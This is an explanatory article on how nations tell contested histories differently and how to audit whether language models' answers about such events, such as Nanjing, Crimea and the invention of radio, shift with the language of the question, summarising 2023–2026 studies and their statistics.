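# How language models should answer questions about historical events that nations tell differently

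## What nations disagree about, and how a language model comes to answer

A contested event is a past event about which at least two nations teach or officially hold conflicting accounts. Japan and its neighbours disagree about the Second World War in Asia. Israelis and Palestinians disagree about the war of 1948, including what to call it, and Russians and Italians disagree about whether Popov or Marconi invented radio. People used to learn about such events mainly from their own country's schoolbooks, newspapers and monuments. Many now also ask a chatbot, which is a language model (a program that has learned to write by processing a very large body of text) used through a chat window. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026). The number of people is probably lower, because someone with two accounts can be counted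 twice, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes, citing a study by OpenAI's researchers.

A Japanese textbook publisher has never had to satisfy Korean readers, but a chatbot answers people in both countries, in their own languages. People in one country don't normally see the answers given in the other.

### Kinds of disagreement

Two nations can disagree about an event in at least eight ways. Most of the examples below come from East Asia, where researchers have compared the countries' school textbooks.

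- Whether it happened: some Japanese nationalists hold that the Nanjing Massacre, the Japanese army's mass killing of prisoners and civilians in the Chinese capital from December 1937, is an illusion or a fabrication, as the historian Tokushi Kasahara recounts in *Reconciling Narratives of the Nanjing Massacre in Japanese and Chinese Textbooks*.
- How many died: a Chinese textbook puts the Nanjing dead at more than 300,000 and a Japanese one at "a reported 200,000", in excerpts that *School Textbooks and East Asia's History Wars*, an article for teachers, prints together.
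- What to call it: the war that Americans call the Vietnam War is the American War in Vietnam.
- What caused it: Taiwanese pupils read that Japan surrendered in 1945 after Nationalist offensives and the atomic bombs, while pupils in mainland China read of the bombs, the Soviet declaration of war and a general counterattack by Chinese forces and people.
- Who is responsible: a South Korean textbook names imperial Japan as the power that took women to its bases and forced them into sexual work (the "comfort women"), where a Japanese one has only that many Korean women "were sent" to factories or the battlefront, with nobody doing the sending.
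- Which legal label fits: the Allied tribunal in Tokyo convicted Japanese leaders of waging aggressive war, and in 1995 a committee of Liberal Democratic Party politicians published a book that rejected the judgment and described the war as one that liberated Asia.
- Who deserves the credit: Brazilians commonly name Alberto Santos-Dumont as the inventor of the aeroplane, and Americans name the Wright brothers.
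- What to leave out: none of the South Korean textbooks in the same comparison mentioned the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Evidence can do much to settle whether an event happened, less to settle how many people died, and less still to settle what to call the event. A legal label depends on a definition as well as the facts, so two people can agree about every killing and still disagree about the label. Omissions are hard to catch when checking a model's answer, because every sentence in the answer may be true. They are also not always the omissions a reader would expect. None of the Chinese textbooks in the comparison mentioned comfort women, although many of the women came from China.

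### How a national narrative is made and kept

A national narrative is the account of an event that a nation's schools, media, officials and monuments commonly give. *Why national narratives are perpetuated* (Grever and van der Vlies, 2017) uses the term a little more broadly, for stories about a nation's origin and achievements that make sense of the past and hold a community together in the present. The nation is the main character in these stories, waging war, suffering defeat and triumphing.

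Nation states and professional historians created these stories. In the nineteenth century, the new nation states paid for history to become a profession. Historians presented their work as impartial criticism of sources, but they also produced the national historiographies, school history and textbooks that passed on patriotic values. Textbooks still have unusual authority. Textbook writers present themselves as all-knowing narrators, pupils take the contents as what everyone ought to know, and the choices behind the text stay hidden.

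Governments differ in how tightly they control school history. Grever and van der Vlies list France, Germany, the United States and Japan among the countries where national or other governments control curricula and textbooks, while the Dutch government does not screen textbooks. In Russia, President Putin asked historians for a single school history free of "internal contradictions and ambiguities". State control cannot fully explain why old national narratives persist, since they also survive where no ministry prescribes them. From their reading of the research, Grever and van der Vlies attribute this partly to how textbooks organise their material: how they divide history into periods, which pictures they repeat, and how even chapters on other countries subtly support the national story.

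Several of these forces affected how Japan presented the Nanjing Massacre in the early 2000s. Kasahara found that only one of the eight history textbooks then used in junior high schools gave a figure for the dead. Its publisher had resisted pressure from the education ministry to drop the number. Conservative critics then campaigned against the book, and its market share fell to 3.1%. The book with just over half the market said that a massive number of Chinese were killed but gave no figure. On the other side, citizens' groups campaigned against a textbook by nationalist authors, which ended up with about 0.4% of the market. In 2005 a prefectural peace museum removed the words "Nanjing Massacre" and a photograph of atrocities from its chronology, leaving the date on which the army captured the city.

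Kasahara was involved in this dispute as one of the Japanese contributors to a joint textbook with Chinese and South Korean colleagues, but his account suggests that there is no single Japanese version of the massacre. The foreign ministry accepted that the killing of many noncombatants could not be denied, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1997 against the education ministry for rejecting a historian's description of the massacre. A Chinese student of Kasahara's asked 221 Japanese and 524 Chinese college students whether the massacre took place. All the Chinese students said yes. Of the Japanese students, 79.2% said yes, 6.8% said no and 14% did not know. The survey was a student project, so it does not measure national opinion.

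Nations within a single country can also tell history differently. Brytskyi (2026) compared Bosniak, Croat and Serb textbooks in Bosnia and Herzegovina and found that they teach parallel histories, each with its own account of which territory belongs to whom. Speakers of the three communities' languages understand one another easily. A designer who infers the asker's nation from the language of a question will make mistakes there, and also with Spanish, Arabic or English, which many nations share.

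### Why honest historians still differ

Nations can agree on the facts of an event and still tell it differently, though sometimes one side simply has its facts wrong. In a project that began in 2007, researchers at Stanford University compared nineteen textbooks from China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States and found, with some notable exceptions, little disagreement about facts. The textbooks differed sharply in which facts they selected, stressed and omitted, and in the larger story those facts served. According to *School Textbooks and East Asia's History Wars*, the Chinese, Japanese and American passages on Nanjing hardly contradict one another apart from the death toll. But the Chinese passage gives the impression of a planned, six-week slaughter, while the American one presents Nanjing as an example of what Japanese troops did to cities that held out.

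Historians can't record everything that happened, so they select what to include according to the question they are asking. Two historians can therefore explain Japan's surrender differently without either being dishonest. One studying the last cabinet meetings in Tokyo will give most weight to the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack, while one studying the war in China will look at the losses the Japanese army had already suffered in years of fighting there.

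The same person can even give conflicting accounts of the same history. History for Peace, a teaching project, published a description of interviews with history teachers in Kyrgyzstan about the Soviet Union. One teacher gave two accounts, both based on his own family's experience. Speaking as a loyal servant of the newly independent state, he described a colonial and totalitarian empire that had persecuted his father and grandfather for their noble background. Speaking as a teacher who had lost income and status after 1991, he described a caring state that had made his studies possible after his father died.

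Revisionism here means the distortion or denial of well-documented events for political ends, which is separate from the disagreements described above. Historians also revise their views when new evidence turns up, as an ordinary part of their work, and the two can sound alike. The nationalist textbook in Japan did not deny the killing at Nanjing. A footnote conceded that the army had killed and wounded many soldiers and civilians, then added that views differ on the historical facts, including the casualty estimate, and that the debate continues. A careful historian might write nearly the same sentence about the number of dead. But when applied to "the historical facts" in general, the sentence casts doubt on the event itself, and a language model can easily produce sentences like it.

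### How a model produces an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a chatbot. They first collect, clean and filter text, much of it from the web. In the next stage, pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, essentially guessing the next piece of text repeatedly, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections after wrong guesses. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The resulting base model is good at continuing text plausibly. It has learned patterns from whatever the collected text said about 1937 or 1948, and holds no list of approved facts about those years.

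What happened to be in the collection is very uneven. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is a usual starting point, and *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) sets each language's share of its pages beside its share of the world's speakers:

| Language | Share of web pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 |
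| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 |

Japanese and Chinese, the languages of the two sides in the Nanjing dispute, supply equal numbers of pages, although Chinese has more than nine times as many speakers. Other pairs are less balanced. In FineWeb-2, a large collection of web text in languages other than English, *Apertus* (2025) counts about six and a half Japanese documents for every Korean one. Figures in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) put Turkish at about twice the share of Arabic or Persian in the July 2026 crawl. These are counts of pages or documents, which vary in length and quality, and developers also change the mix when they filter. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, kept only a tenth or a third of the documents in each of twenty languages with plenty of text, including Japanese and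 Chinese.

The text that models train on seems to be even more heavily English than the web. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, had openly downloadable models write 100,000 passages each without a prompt, and used the languages of those passages to estimate the mix of languages in the training data. English made up a much larger share than it does on the web. The method is indirect, but for Llama 2, one of the few models whose makers published the mix, the estimated ranking of languages matched the published one fairly well (a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). They also found that models' scores on questions about Japanese culture loosely followed the amount of computing spent on Japanese text, not the total amount of training. This suggests that a bigger model does not automatically know more about a particular country.

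Outsiders can seldom look up the mix of languages in a model's pretraining text. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) reviewed the documentation of 41 model releases and found that only two met their standard for disclosing these languages. Llama 2 met it, but its successor, Llama 3.1, did not. The sample included only models whose weights anyone can download, so it leaves out the closed models behind many popular chatbots.

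After pretraining, developers use post-training to shape how the model behaves towards users. They train it further on examples of good answers, then reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise those they do not. The model can pick up habits at this stage, such as hedging, refusing, or setting out several views when a question involves a national dispute.

The other two ingredients, system instructions and retrieval, belong to the product around the model. System instructions are directions that the company running the chatbot places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The company might use them to keep answers short, or to make the model name the parties whenever it reports a disagreement, and it can change them quickly. Retrieval means fetching documents, for example by web search, for the model to use in its answer. With retrieval on, an answer about a border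 war may depend more on the pages a search has just returned than on pretraining.

### Why the language of the question can matter

A language model's answer can depend on the query language, which is the language the user asks in. The model computes its answer from the words it is given, and most Hungarian text about Transylvania was written by Hungarians. A question in Hungarian can therefore make the model more likely to give the Hungarian account rather than the Romanian one. Retrieval can have the same effect if a search in Hungarian returns mostly Hungarian pages.

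Models do behave like this at least some of the time. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) reports predictable differences between answers in Romanian, Hungarian and Russian, but also that answers changed with the format of the question and between identical runs. The variation between runs makes differences between languages harder to measure. The program that generates the text usually picks among likely continuations partly at random, so answers in two languages may differ only by chance.

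Some evidence points the other way. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) had models score how the power of state and society rose and fell through countries' histories, then repeated the exercise in the local language for five countries. The models often wrote their reasoning in English whatever the language of the prompt, and the scores seemed to depend more on the historical record than on the prompt's language. The researchers call the remaining shifts a lower bound on language sensitivity. Scoring a country's institutions on a scale is also very different from answering a question in Korean about who was to blame.

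When the answer changes with the language of the question, users have no way of noticing. *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of who gets credit for inventions, gives the example of a class in Lisbon that may be told about Santos-Dumont when it asks in Portuguese but not when it asks in English, with no notice in either case that the language made a difference. How much the answers changed varied widely between models, and the study concludes that the behaviour is "a design outcome rather than an inevitability", which would mean that somebody has to decide how models should behave.

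### What a designer has to settle

Historians were arguing over some of the same choices long before there were chatbots. The Georg Eckert Institute's *International Textbook Cooperation* page dates its talks on schoolbooks between Germany and France to 1951, with Poland following in 1972 and Israel in 1981. Others are new, because no textbook commission ever had to answer every reader separately, in any language, within seconds. Suppose three people ask a chatbot about the comfort women, one in Japanese, one in Korean and one in English. Whoever is responsible for the answers needs to know:

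- Do the three answers differ in substance, by more than the model's ordinary variation from run to run?
- If they do, does the difference come from pretraining, post-training, system instructions or retrieval?
- Which statements should all three people get as plain fact, and which should come with the name of whoever holds them?
- Where a real disagreement remains, should the model write one account that covers it, or set out several?
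- Apart from the language itself, what may change between the three answers: the names of things, the examples, the amount of background, or the claims too? And what if a law in one country forbids one of the answers?
- At which stage should the developer make the change, and how will anyone know that it worked in Korean as well as in English?

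## How to test whether a model's history changes with the language of the question

An audit tests models by asking them a fixed set of questions and coding the answers. For a contested event, it should show whether a model's answers differ more between two languages than within the same language. Disputed inventions are a good place to learn the method because checking whether an answer about the invention of radio mentions Popov takes much less judgment than checking whether an answer plays down a massacre.

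The example here is *Same question, different history*, for which William Guey and four colleagues wrote 1,380 fixed questions in twelve languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. In June 2026 they asked each of eleven models every question five times, which produced 75,896 coded answers. Five of the models came from Chinese developers, five from American developers and one from a European developer.

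### Choose the disputes before seeing any answers

An auditor who tests forty disputes and keeps the twenty most striking will find a language effect even if disputes in general show none. The team therefore fixed its selection rule before collecting data. Each question had to take the form "who invented or discovered it", the main claimants had to come from at least two nations, and at least one peer-reviewed source had to document the rival claims. The team did not publicly register the rule, so readers have to trust that it was set before data collection.

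The rule still produced a lopsided set of disputes. Most concern Western science and technology, nine of the twelve languages are European, and only printing has a Chinese claimant. The audit's findings about Chinese therefore rest on one dispute. Someone auditing accounts of wars should first list the nations they want to draw conclusions about, then find several disputes for each.

An auditor also needs to assign each claimant a language. The team used the dominant language of the nation that mainly makes the claim, so it assigned Nikola Tesla English despite his Serbian origins. For a war or a border, an auditor would assign languages to claims instead of people.

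The audit also needs a control, a dispute in which the language of the question should not affect the answer. The team used the dispute over who invented magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The three main claimants are all English speakers, so no language should favour one of them over another. If the audit still finds a sizeable effect there, something other than national rivalry is producing it.

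### Write matched questions

The team wrote an open question and a contrastive question for every dispute. For the invention of radio, the open question is who invented it, and the contrastive question is which of two named claimants did. The team put the two names in both orders so that the order could not favour either claimant.

Among answers to open questions, 11.2% presented one claimant as settled fact and named no rival, compared with 3.1% of answers to contrastive questions. The overall figure of 4.6% is low partly because more than four-fifths of the questions already contained a rival's name. Few people who ask who invented the aeroplane will mention Santos-Dumont, so 11.2% is probably the better guide to what users get.

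Some audits make models take a side. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* required 13 models to answer "yes" or "no" to 14 statements, and forbade "it depends". One statement was that the Treaty of Trianon of 1920 was a historical injustice to the Hungarian population. A model that would normally explain the disagreement can't do so in this format, so the audit misses the behaviour a designer most wants to see.

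The forced yes/no answers were also unstable. Over four identical runs, models gave the same answer every time in only 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, and 81% in Russian. When the researchers asked for a score from 1 to 10 instead, models often contradicted their own yes/no answers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) also reports notable differences between scores and free-text answers, and relies mainly on free text because it is closer to real use. If a language gap appears in yes/no answers but disappears in free text, the answer format is the likely cause.

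### Check the translations, then vary them

Translation and scoring errors can create a false language effect. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, investigated why models did worse on school maths problems in languages other than English. GPT-5 scored 17.6 percentage points lower in French. The scoring script had misread French numbers, in which 2.000 can mean two thousand, and some questions contained translation errors even though humans had translated them. (One German question was missing the word "not".) Fixing both problems reduced the gap to 1.2 points.

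Translation errors are harder to catch in history audits than in maths tests. A run of wrong answers to a maths problem eventually leads someone to the bad translation, but a question about 1948 has no answer key to check against. If a translator renders "the 1948 war" in Hebrew as the War of Independence, the Hebrew question contains one side's name for the event. A script that collects death tolls also has to read 300.000 and 300,000 as the same number.

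The usual translation checks are not expensive. For *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia, researchers recruited experienced translators, gave some questions to several of them to see whether they agreed, and used software to translate some of the translations back into English.

Even a correct translation is only one of many possible wordings. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. GPT-3.5, now an old model, came out 2.1 units further to the economic right in Spanish than in English. When the researchers reworded the statements in all the languages, the shift vanished (−0.03). But when they used a second, independent translation, twelve of the thirteen most robust shifts kept their direction and remained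 robust.

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. They scored each passage by where it fell between the same model's arguments for and against. Replacing one word of the request with a synonym moved the score by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language. All eleven models showed a similar pattern across languages. This could be a real effect of language, but it could also come from translation errors, since every model received the same translations. Peter and colleagues' French gap looked much the same before they found such errors.

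A second translation and a paraphrase of each question in each language would help separate the effect of language from the effect of wording. If the answers to two English versions of a question differ as much as the answers to the English and Russian versions, wording is enough to explain the difference. The invention audit used only one wording of each question in each language, so wording may account for part of the language effect it reported.

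### Repeat the questions

A model's answers vary from run to run, so one answer per language is weak evidence. The temperature setting controls this randomness, and the invention audit used a moderate 0.7. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to zero, which makes the model take the most likely continuation almost every time. Suppose a model asked for a one-word answer gives Popov 60% of the time in Russian and 40% in English. At temperature zero, it would always give Popov in Russian and never in English, so a difference of 20 points would become one of 100.

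Five repeats of each request are about enough. In Miller's worked example, four repeats cut the variance of an average score by half, and no number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds. The money is better spent on more wordings. Amayuelas and colleagues found that 88% of the variation in their scores lay between differently worded requests to the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. Setting the temperature to zero barely changed this.

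Auditors should also read some answers before starting the full run. Two models in the invention audit used up their output allowance on internal reasoning, and one of them, GLM-5.1, finished only about 23% of its answers. The team switched off reasoning in both models and ran the questions again, so the audit describes how these two behave without reasoning. Otherwise, the cut-off answers would have looked like erasure, since they had less room to name a rival. Cut-off answers can also look like a language effect. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues, 2026) capped the length of answers, and those that broke off mid-sentence were concentrated among the Norwegian ones.

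### Code the answers

Nobody is going to read 75,896 answers, so the team used two model judges, which are language models that classify or score other models' answers. For each answer, a judge ticked off which claimants it named from a fixed list. The judge then chose one of three codes: erasure (one side's claim presented as settled, with no rival named), partial (a main claimant plus a rival, or a remark that credit is disputed) or contested (the matter presented as open). GPT-4o mini coded ten of the models and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite coded GPT-4o mini's own answers, so that neither judged itself. Gemini also coded the answers of the nine models that neither judge had produced, which gave the team a measure of agreement:

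| Decision | Agreement (%) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer name this claimant? | 98.4 | 0.95 |
| Is it erasure? | 97.0 | 0.60 |
| Is it erasure, partial or contested? | 79.1 | 0.61 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. The judges agreed on erasure 97.0% of the time, but erasure is so rare that two judges guessing at the right overall rate would agree about 92.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.970 − 0.925) / (1 − 0.925) = 0.60. The judges agreed well on who gets named, so those results are more reliable than the erasure rates. The team treats the distinction between "partial" and "contested" as exploratory.

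Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. No human coded any of the answers, and *Same question, different history* calls human validation the most important next step. According to its main text, the judges worked only from the answer, but its supplement lists the question, its language and each claimant's associated language among their inputs. If the supplement is right, a judge coding an answer to a Russian question was given the question's language and told that Popov was the Russian claimant, which might have made it more likely to find him in the answer. Auditors should keep this information from their judges.

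Other research gives reasons to be careful with model judges. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o was the most consistent judge across languages, but its kappa was at best 0.54. Newer judges still differ in how strictly they grade. When Amayuelas and colleagues had three of them grade the same pairs of arguments for even-handedness, the share that passed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, although the judges agreed about which topics came out worst. A bad judge can hide a difference as well as invent one. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that an unvalidated judge would have masked most of the gap between question languages on one benchmark. Yet *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of 33 papers that used model judges across languages, reports that relying on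 a single judge is widespread.

One remedy is to use judges from different places. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings, used a Western, a Middle Eastern and a Chinese model as judges and counted an answer as authoritarian only if all three agreed. This limits the effect of any one judge's slant but will miss borderline cases. Human coders are still necessary in every language of the audit. If the coders and the judge agree on 97% of 200 random answers in a language, the margin of error is about 2.4 points either way. Those 200 answers would include only about nine erasures at the rate found here, so the coders should also check an extra batch of answers that the judge has marked as erasure.

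### Turn the codes into measures

Three measures cover most of what a designer needs:

- In-language advantage: the percentage of answers that mention a nation's claim when the question is in that nation's language, minus the percentage that mention it in all other languages. For Popov this is 85 − 48 = 37 percentage points.
- Erasure rate: the number of answers that present one side's claim as settled and name no rival claim, divided by the number of coded answers.
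- Consistency rate: the chance that two answers to the same question, one from each of two languages, get the same code. If a model mentions a claim in a share *p* of its answers in one language and *q* in the other, this is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

The consistency rate means little by itself, because answers also vary within a language. If a model mentions Popov in 85% of its Russian answers and 48% of its English ones, its consistency rate is 0.85 × 0.48 + 0.15 × 0.52, or 49%. But two Russian answers would match only 75% of the time and two English ones 50%, an average of 62%. The language of the question accounts for the drop from 62% to 49%.

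That drop always equals the square of the difference between the two shares (here 0.37² = 0.137). A ten-point difference between languages therefore lowers the consistency rate by just one point, and an auditor who reports only that rate will probably miss the difference.

High consistency isn't always good either, since a model that never mentions Popov in any language has a perfect score. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) similarly warns that model judges can be consistent across languages and systematically wrong. The erasure rate catches some of these cases, so it should appear next to the consistency rate.

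### What the invention audit found

The in-language advantage varied a great deal between claimants:

| Claimant | Language | Named in that language (%) | Named in other languages (%) | Advantage (points), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85 | 48 | +37 (34 to 39) |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98 | 79 | +19 (16 to 20) |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81 | 66 | +15 (12 to 18) |
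| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89 | 83 | +6 (2 to 9) |
| Mansfield (MRI, control) | English | 98 | 94 | +4 (2 to 5) |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99 | 98 | +2 (1 to 2) |
| Paulescu (insulin) | Romanian | 68 | 69 | −1 (−9 to 6) |

Popov is the extreme case. Averaged over the sample, asking in a claimant's language made models 6.3 percentage points more likely to mention that claimant. Less dominant claimants from outside the English-speaking world gained the most, though Paulescu gained nothing in Romanian, and neither did Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a claimant to the discovery of oxygen, in Swedish. Models named the Wright brothers, Bell and Newton almost every time in every language.

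The team estimates an odds ratio of 1.80 (95% interval 1.33 to 2.43) in its main statistical model, which adjusts for answer length, the form of the question, how heavily a nation commemorates the claimant, and how dominant the claimant is within the dispute. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by 1.80 raises a claimant's chance from 50% to 64%, but from 90% only to 94%.

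The estimate held up fairly well. It stayed between 1.48 and 1.93 whichever dispute the team left out, and was 1.67 with the second judge's codes. It was higher for open questions alone (3.01), which makes sense because a name in the question tends to reappear in the answer whatever the language. The team also worried that a judge might recognise a name more easily in its native script than in transliteration. That would produce an effect only for claimants whose languages don't use the Latin alphabet. The effect was smaller for languages that do (1.49, against 2.20 for the rest), but it was still clear.

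The team describes the control as showing little or no language effect, but all three MRI claimants came up two to four points more often in English, and the interval for Peter Mansfield excludes zero. A cautious reader would treat advantages of up to about four points as background variation. That doesn't change the result for Popov, but it makes Meucci's six-point advantage less convincing.

Erasure was concentrated in a few disputes. It reached 23.6% for insulin, 16.2% for the liquid-fuel rocket and 10.0% for the aeroplane, each of which has a dominant English-language claimant. For radio it was 0.8%. Answers about radio in languages other than Russian often left out Popov, but they nearly always mentioned somebody besides Marconi or said that the credit was disputed.

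The erasure rate also depended on the model, from 0.7% for GLM-5.1 to 11.5% for Grok 4.3. The team attributes some of this variation to shorter answers leaving less room for rival accounts. Length can't explain all of it, because Qwen3.6-Plus wrote about six times as much as GPT-5.3 Chat and erased rival accounts three times as often.

### How certain is the Popov figure?

The interval for Popov can be worked out by hand. The radio dispute has 9,900 answers, spread evenly over twelve languages, which makes 825 answers in Russian and 9,075 in other languages. The margin of error for the difference between two shares *p* and *q*, from *n* and *m* answers, is

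1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*m* )

With *p* = 0.85 and *q* = 0.48, the sum under the square root is 0.000155 + 0.000028, or about 0.00018. The margin is 2.6 points, so the interval runs from 34 to 40 points. The team used a slightly different formula and got 34 to 39.

Both calculations treat the answers as independent. But the 825 Russian answers came from only eleven models, 75 from each, and a model that has named Popov once is likely to name him again. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction from survey research, the design effect, which multiplies the variance by 1 + *ρ*(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of answers per model and *ρ* is the correlation between answers from the same model.

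If the correlation is 0.1, the models' rates of naming Popov would typically differ from the average by about 11 points in Russian and 16 in the other languages, which seems plausible. The design effect is then 1 + 0.1 × 74 = 8.4 for the Russian answers and 1 + 0.1 × 824 = 83.4 for the rest. The sum under the root becomes 0.0013 + 0.0023 = 0.0036, and the margin grows to 11.7 points. The interval runs from 25 to 49, more than four times as wide as before.

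This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because the same eleven models answered in all the languages. A model that tends to list many names will mention Popov more often in both Russian and English, and the subtraction cancels out that tendency. The margin is 8.7 points if the correlation between a model's Russian answers and its other answers is 0.05, half the assumed figure, and 3.7 points if it is the full 0.1. To find the actual margin, an auditor can calculate the advantage separately for each model and see how much the eleven results vary.

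Popov's advantage holds under all of these assumptions, but Meucci's does not. By the same method, Meucci's margin is 9.7 points with no carry-over and 7.2 with half, and both intervals include zero. Intervals that look too narrow for results from a handful of models are the usual sign of this mistake. The odds ratio of 1.80 is more reliable because the team allowed for answers about the same dispute being related. However, *GYROval* says that method needs about 50 groups to be dependable, and the team had only 20 disputes.

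### Separate the language of the question from the language of the answer

Models in the invention audit replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time. The audit therefore measures what users experience, but it can't show whether models mentioned Popov because the question was in Russian or because they were answering in Russian. The team says the most informative next step is an experiment that varies the question's language while keeping the answer's language fixed.

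Nguyen and colleagues used a design that would work. They asked five models 68 questions in English and Norwegian and requested answers in each language, which gives four combinations. Their subject was mostly the length of the answers:

| | Answer in English (words) | Answer in Norwegian (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 428 | 204 |
| Question in Norwegian | 268 | 345 |

Asking a question in Norwegian shortened the answer by 37%, even though all the answers were in English. Longer answers named more claimants in the invention audit, so the language of a question could affect who is mentioned just by changing the answer's length. An auditor should compare answers of similar length before concluding that a model favours one nation's claim.

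Length is hard to compare across languages. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many languages need more tokens than English for the same content. Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions had 20% fewer words than English answers to English questions, but 31% more tokens. This weakens a reassuring finding in *Same question, different history* that answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter than others (666 tokens against 714). English is the most common language among claimants in that audit, so the in-language answers may look short because so many of them are in English.

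In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the missing experiment. They asked eight models about Nigerian official statistics in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, then repeated the questions with a request to answer in English. Average accuracy changed by less than two points in every language, so the language of the answer made almost no difference. However, most of the models' failures were about figures they didn't know in English either. The models that answered the radio questions must have known of Popov, because they named him in about half of their answers in languages other than Russian. Asking those questions in Russian and requesting answers in English would show whether Popov's advantage in Russian comes from the language of the question.

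## What audits have found on wars, borders and atrocities

Audits of how models answer questions about wars, borders and atrocities often report that an answer changed with the language, which can mean three things. The model might make different factual claims, for example saying in one language that Russian troops killed civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha in 2022, and in another that Ukraine staged the killings. It might give the same facts but change the emphasis or wording, for example by calling an event an uprising in one language and a coup in another. Or it might answer in one language and refuse in another. A developer would fix each of these differently, but some audits count them together.

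### Which country owns the territory?

This line of research began with borders. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) took 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list and asked models which claimant each one belongs to. Their dataset, BorderLines, has 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages, with each question asked in English and in the claimants' languages. For the 161 territories with one clear controller, GPT-4 named the controlling country 76.9% of the time in that country's language and 63.2% of the time in the other claimants' languages. This 14-point gap is about as large as Santos-Dumont's advantage in Portuguese.

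GPT-4 had to pick a single country, so the scores leave out some of what it wrote. On Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, it picked Russia when asked in Russian and Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. But the Russian answer also mentioned the international recognition of Ukraine's claim, and the Ukrainian one mentioned that the annexation was illegal. The full answers therefore differ less than the scores suggest.

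When the researchers had GPT-4 begin its answers with "As a UN peacekeeper", the gap fell to about seven points, but new differences appeared in individual disputes. GPT-4 had previously assigned the Golan Heights, which Israel annexed in 1981 and most countries regard as Syrian, to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, but with the instruction it answered Syria in Arabic. It also began to give different answers about Taiwan, assigning the island to Taipei in the traditional characters that Taiwan uses and to Beijing in the simplified characters that mainland China uses.

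Later audits cover more than ownership. *Preserving Historical Truth* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues) collected 500 contested events from 45 countries. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested which side nine models took on 24 political issues, including Kashmir, the Aegean islands and the Kuril islands. It also tested seven of the issues in both parties' languages. The seven models that could answer the translated questions switched sides between the two languages in 18 of 49 cases (36.7%). GPT-4o mini, for example, supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

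Some of this switching probably has nothing to do with language. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models gave a different answer to at least one of three English wordings of the question. The team also used machine translation, and one of the Russian questions they print has lost the word "justified", so it asks roughly which side took part in the 2022 conflict. The translations they print also list two countries to choose from, which pushes a model to pick one.

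Of the 18 issues that the team translated from English, GPT-5 changed its stance on three, DeepSeek on seven and Grok 3 mini on one. The team used three wordings to ask each model who owns Crimea, and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Six of the seven models, including GPT-5, sided with Ukraine under every method the team tried, including translation, although Gemini gave the opposite answer to at least one English wording. GPT-4 had switched sides on a very similar question in 2023, so newer models probably answer this one more consistently.

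Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models in English and traditional Chinese. The abstract of the paper, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, reports language bias in 15 of the models, but in the results only 12 have different scores in the two languages, mostly by one or two questions out of ten.

DeepSeek Chat had the largest gap, passing five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko reports this as statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), using a formula that is unreliable for such small numbers. Four questions got different grades in the two languages, and all four passed only in Chinese. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of all four going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. None of the gaps for individual models is therefore strong evidence of a difference between the languages.

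Ko suggests that DeepSeek's developers may have tuned the English answers to spread Beijing's position abroad. A simpler possibility is that the traditional characters caused the difference, as they did with GPT-4 in some of Li and colleagues' tests, but Ko did not try simplified characters.

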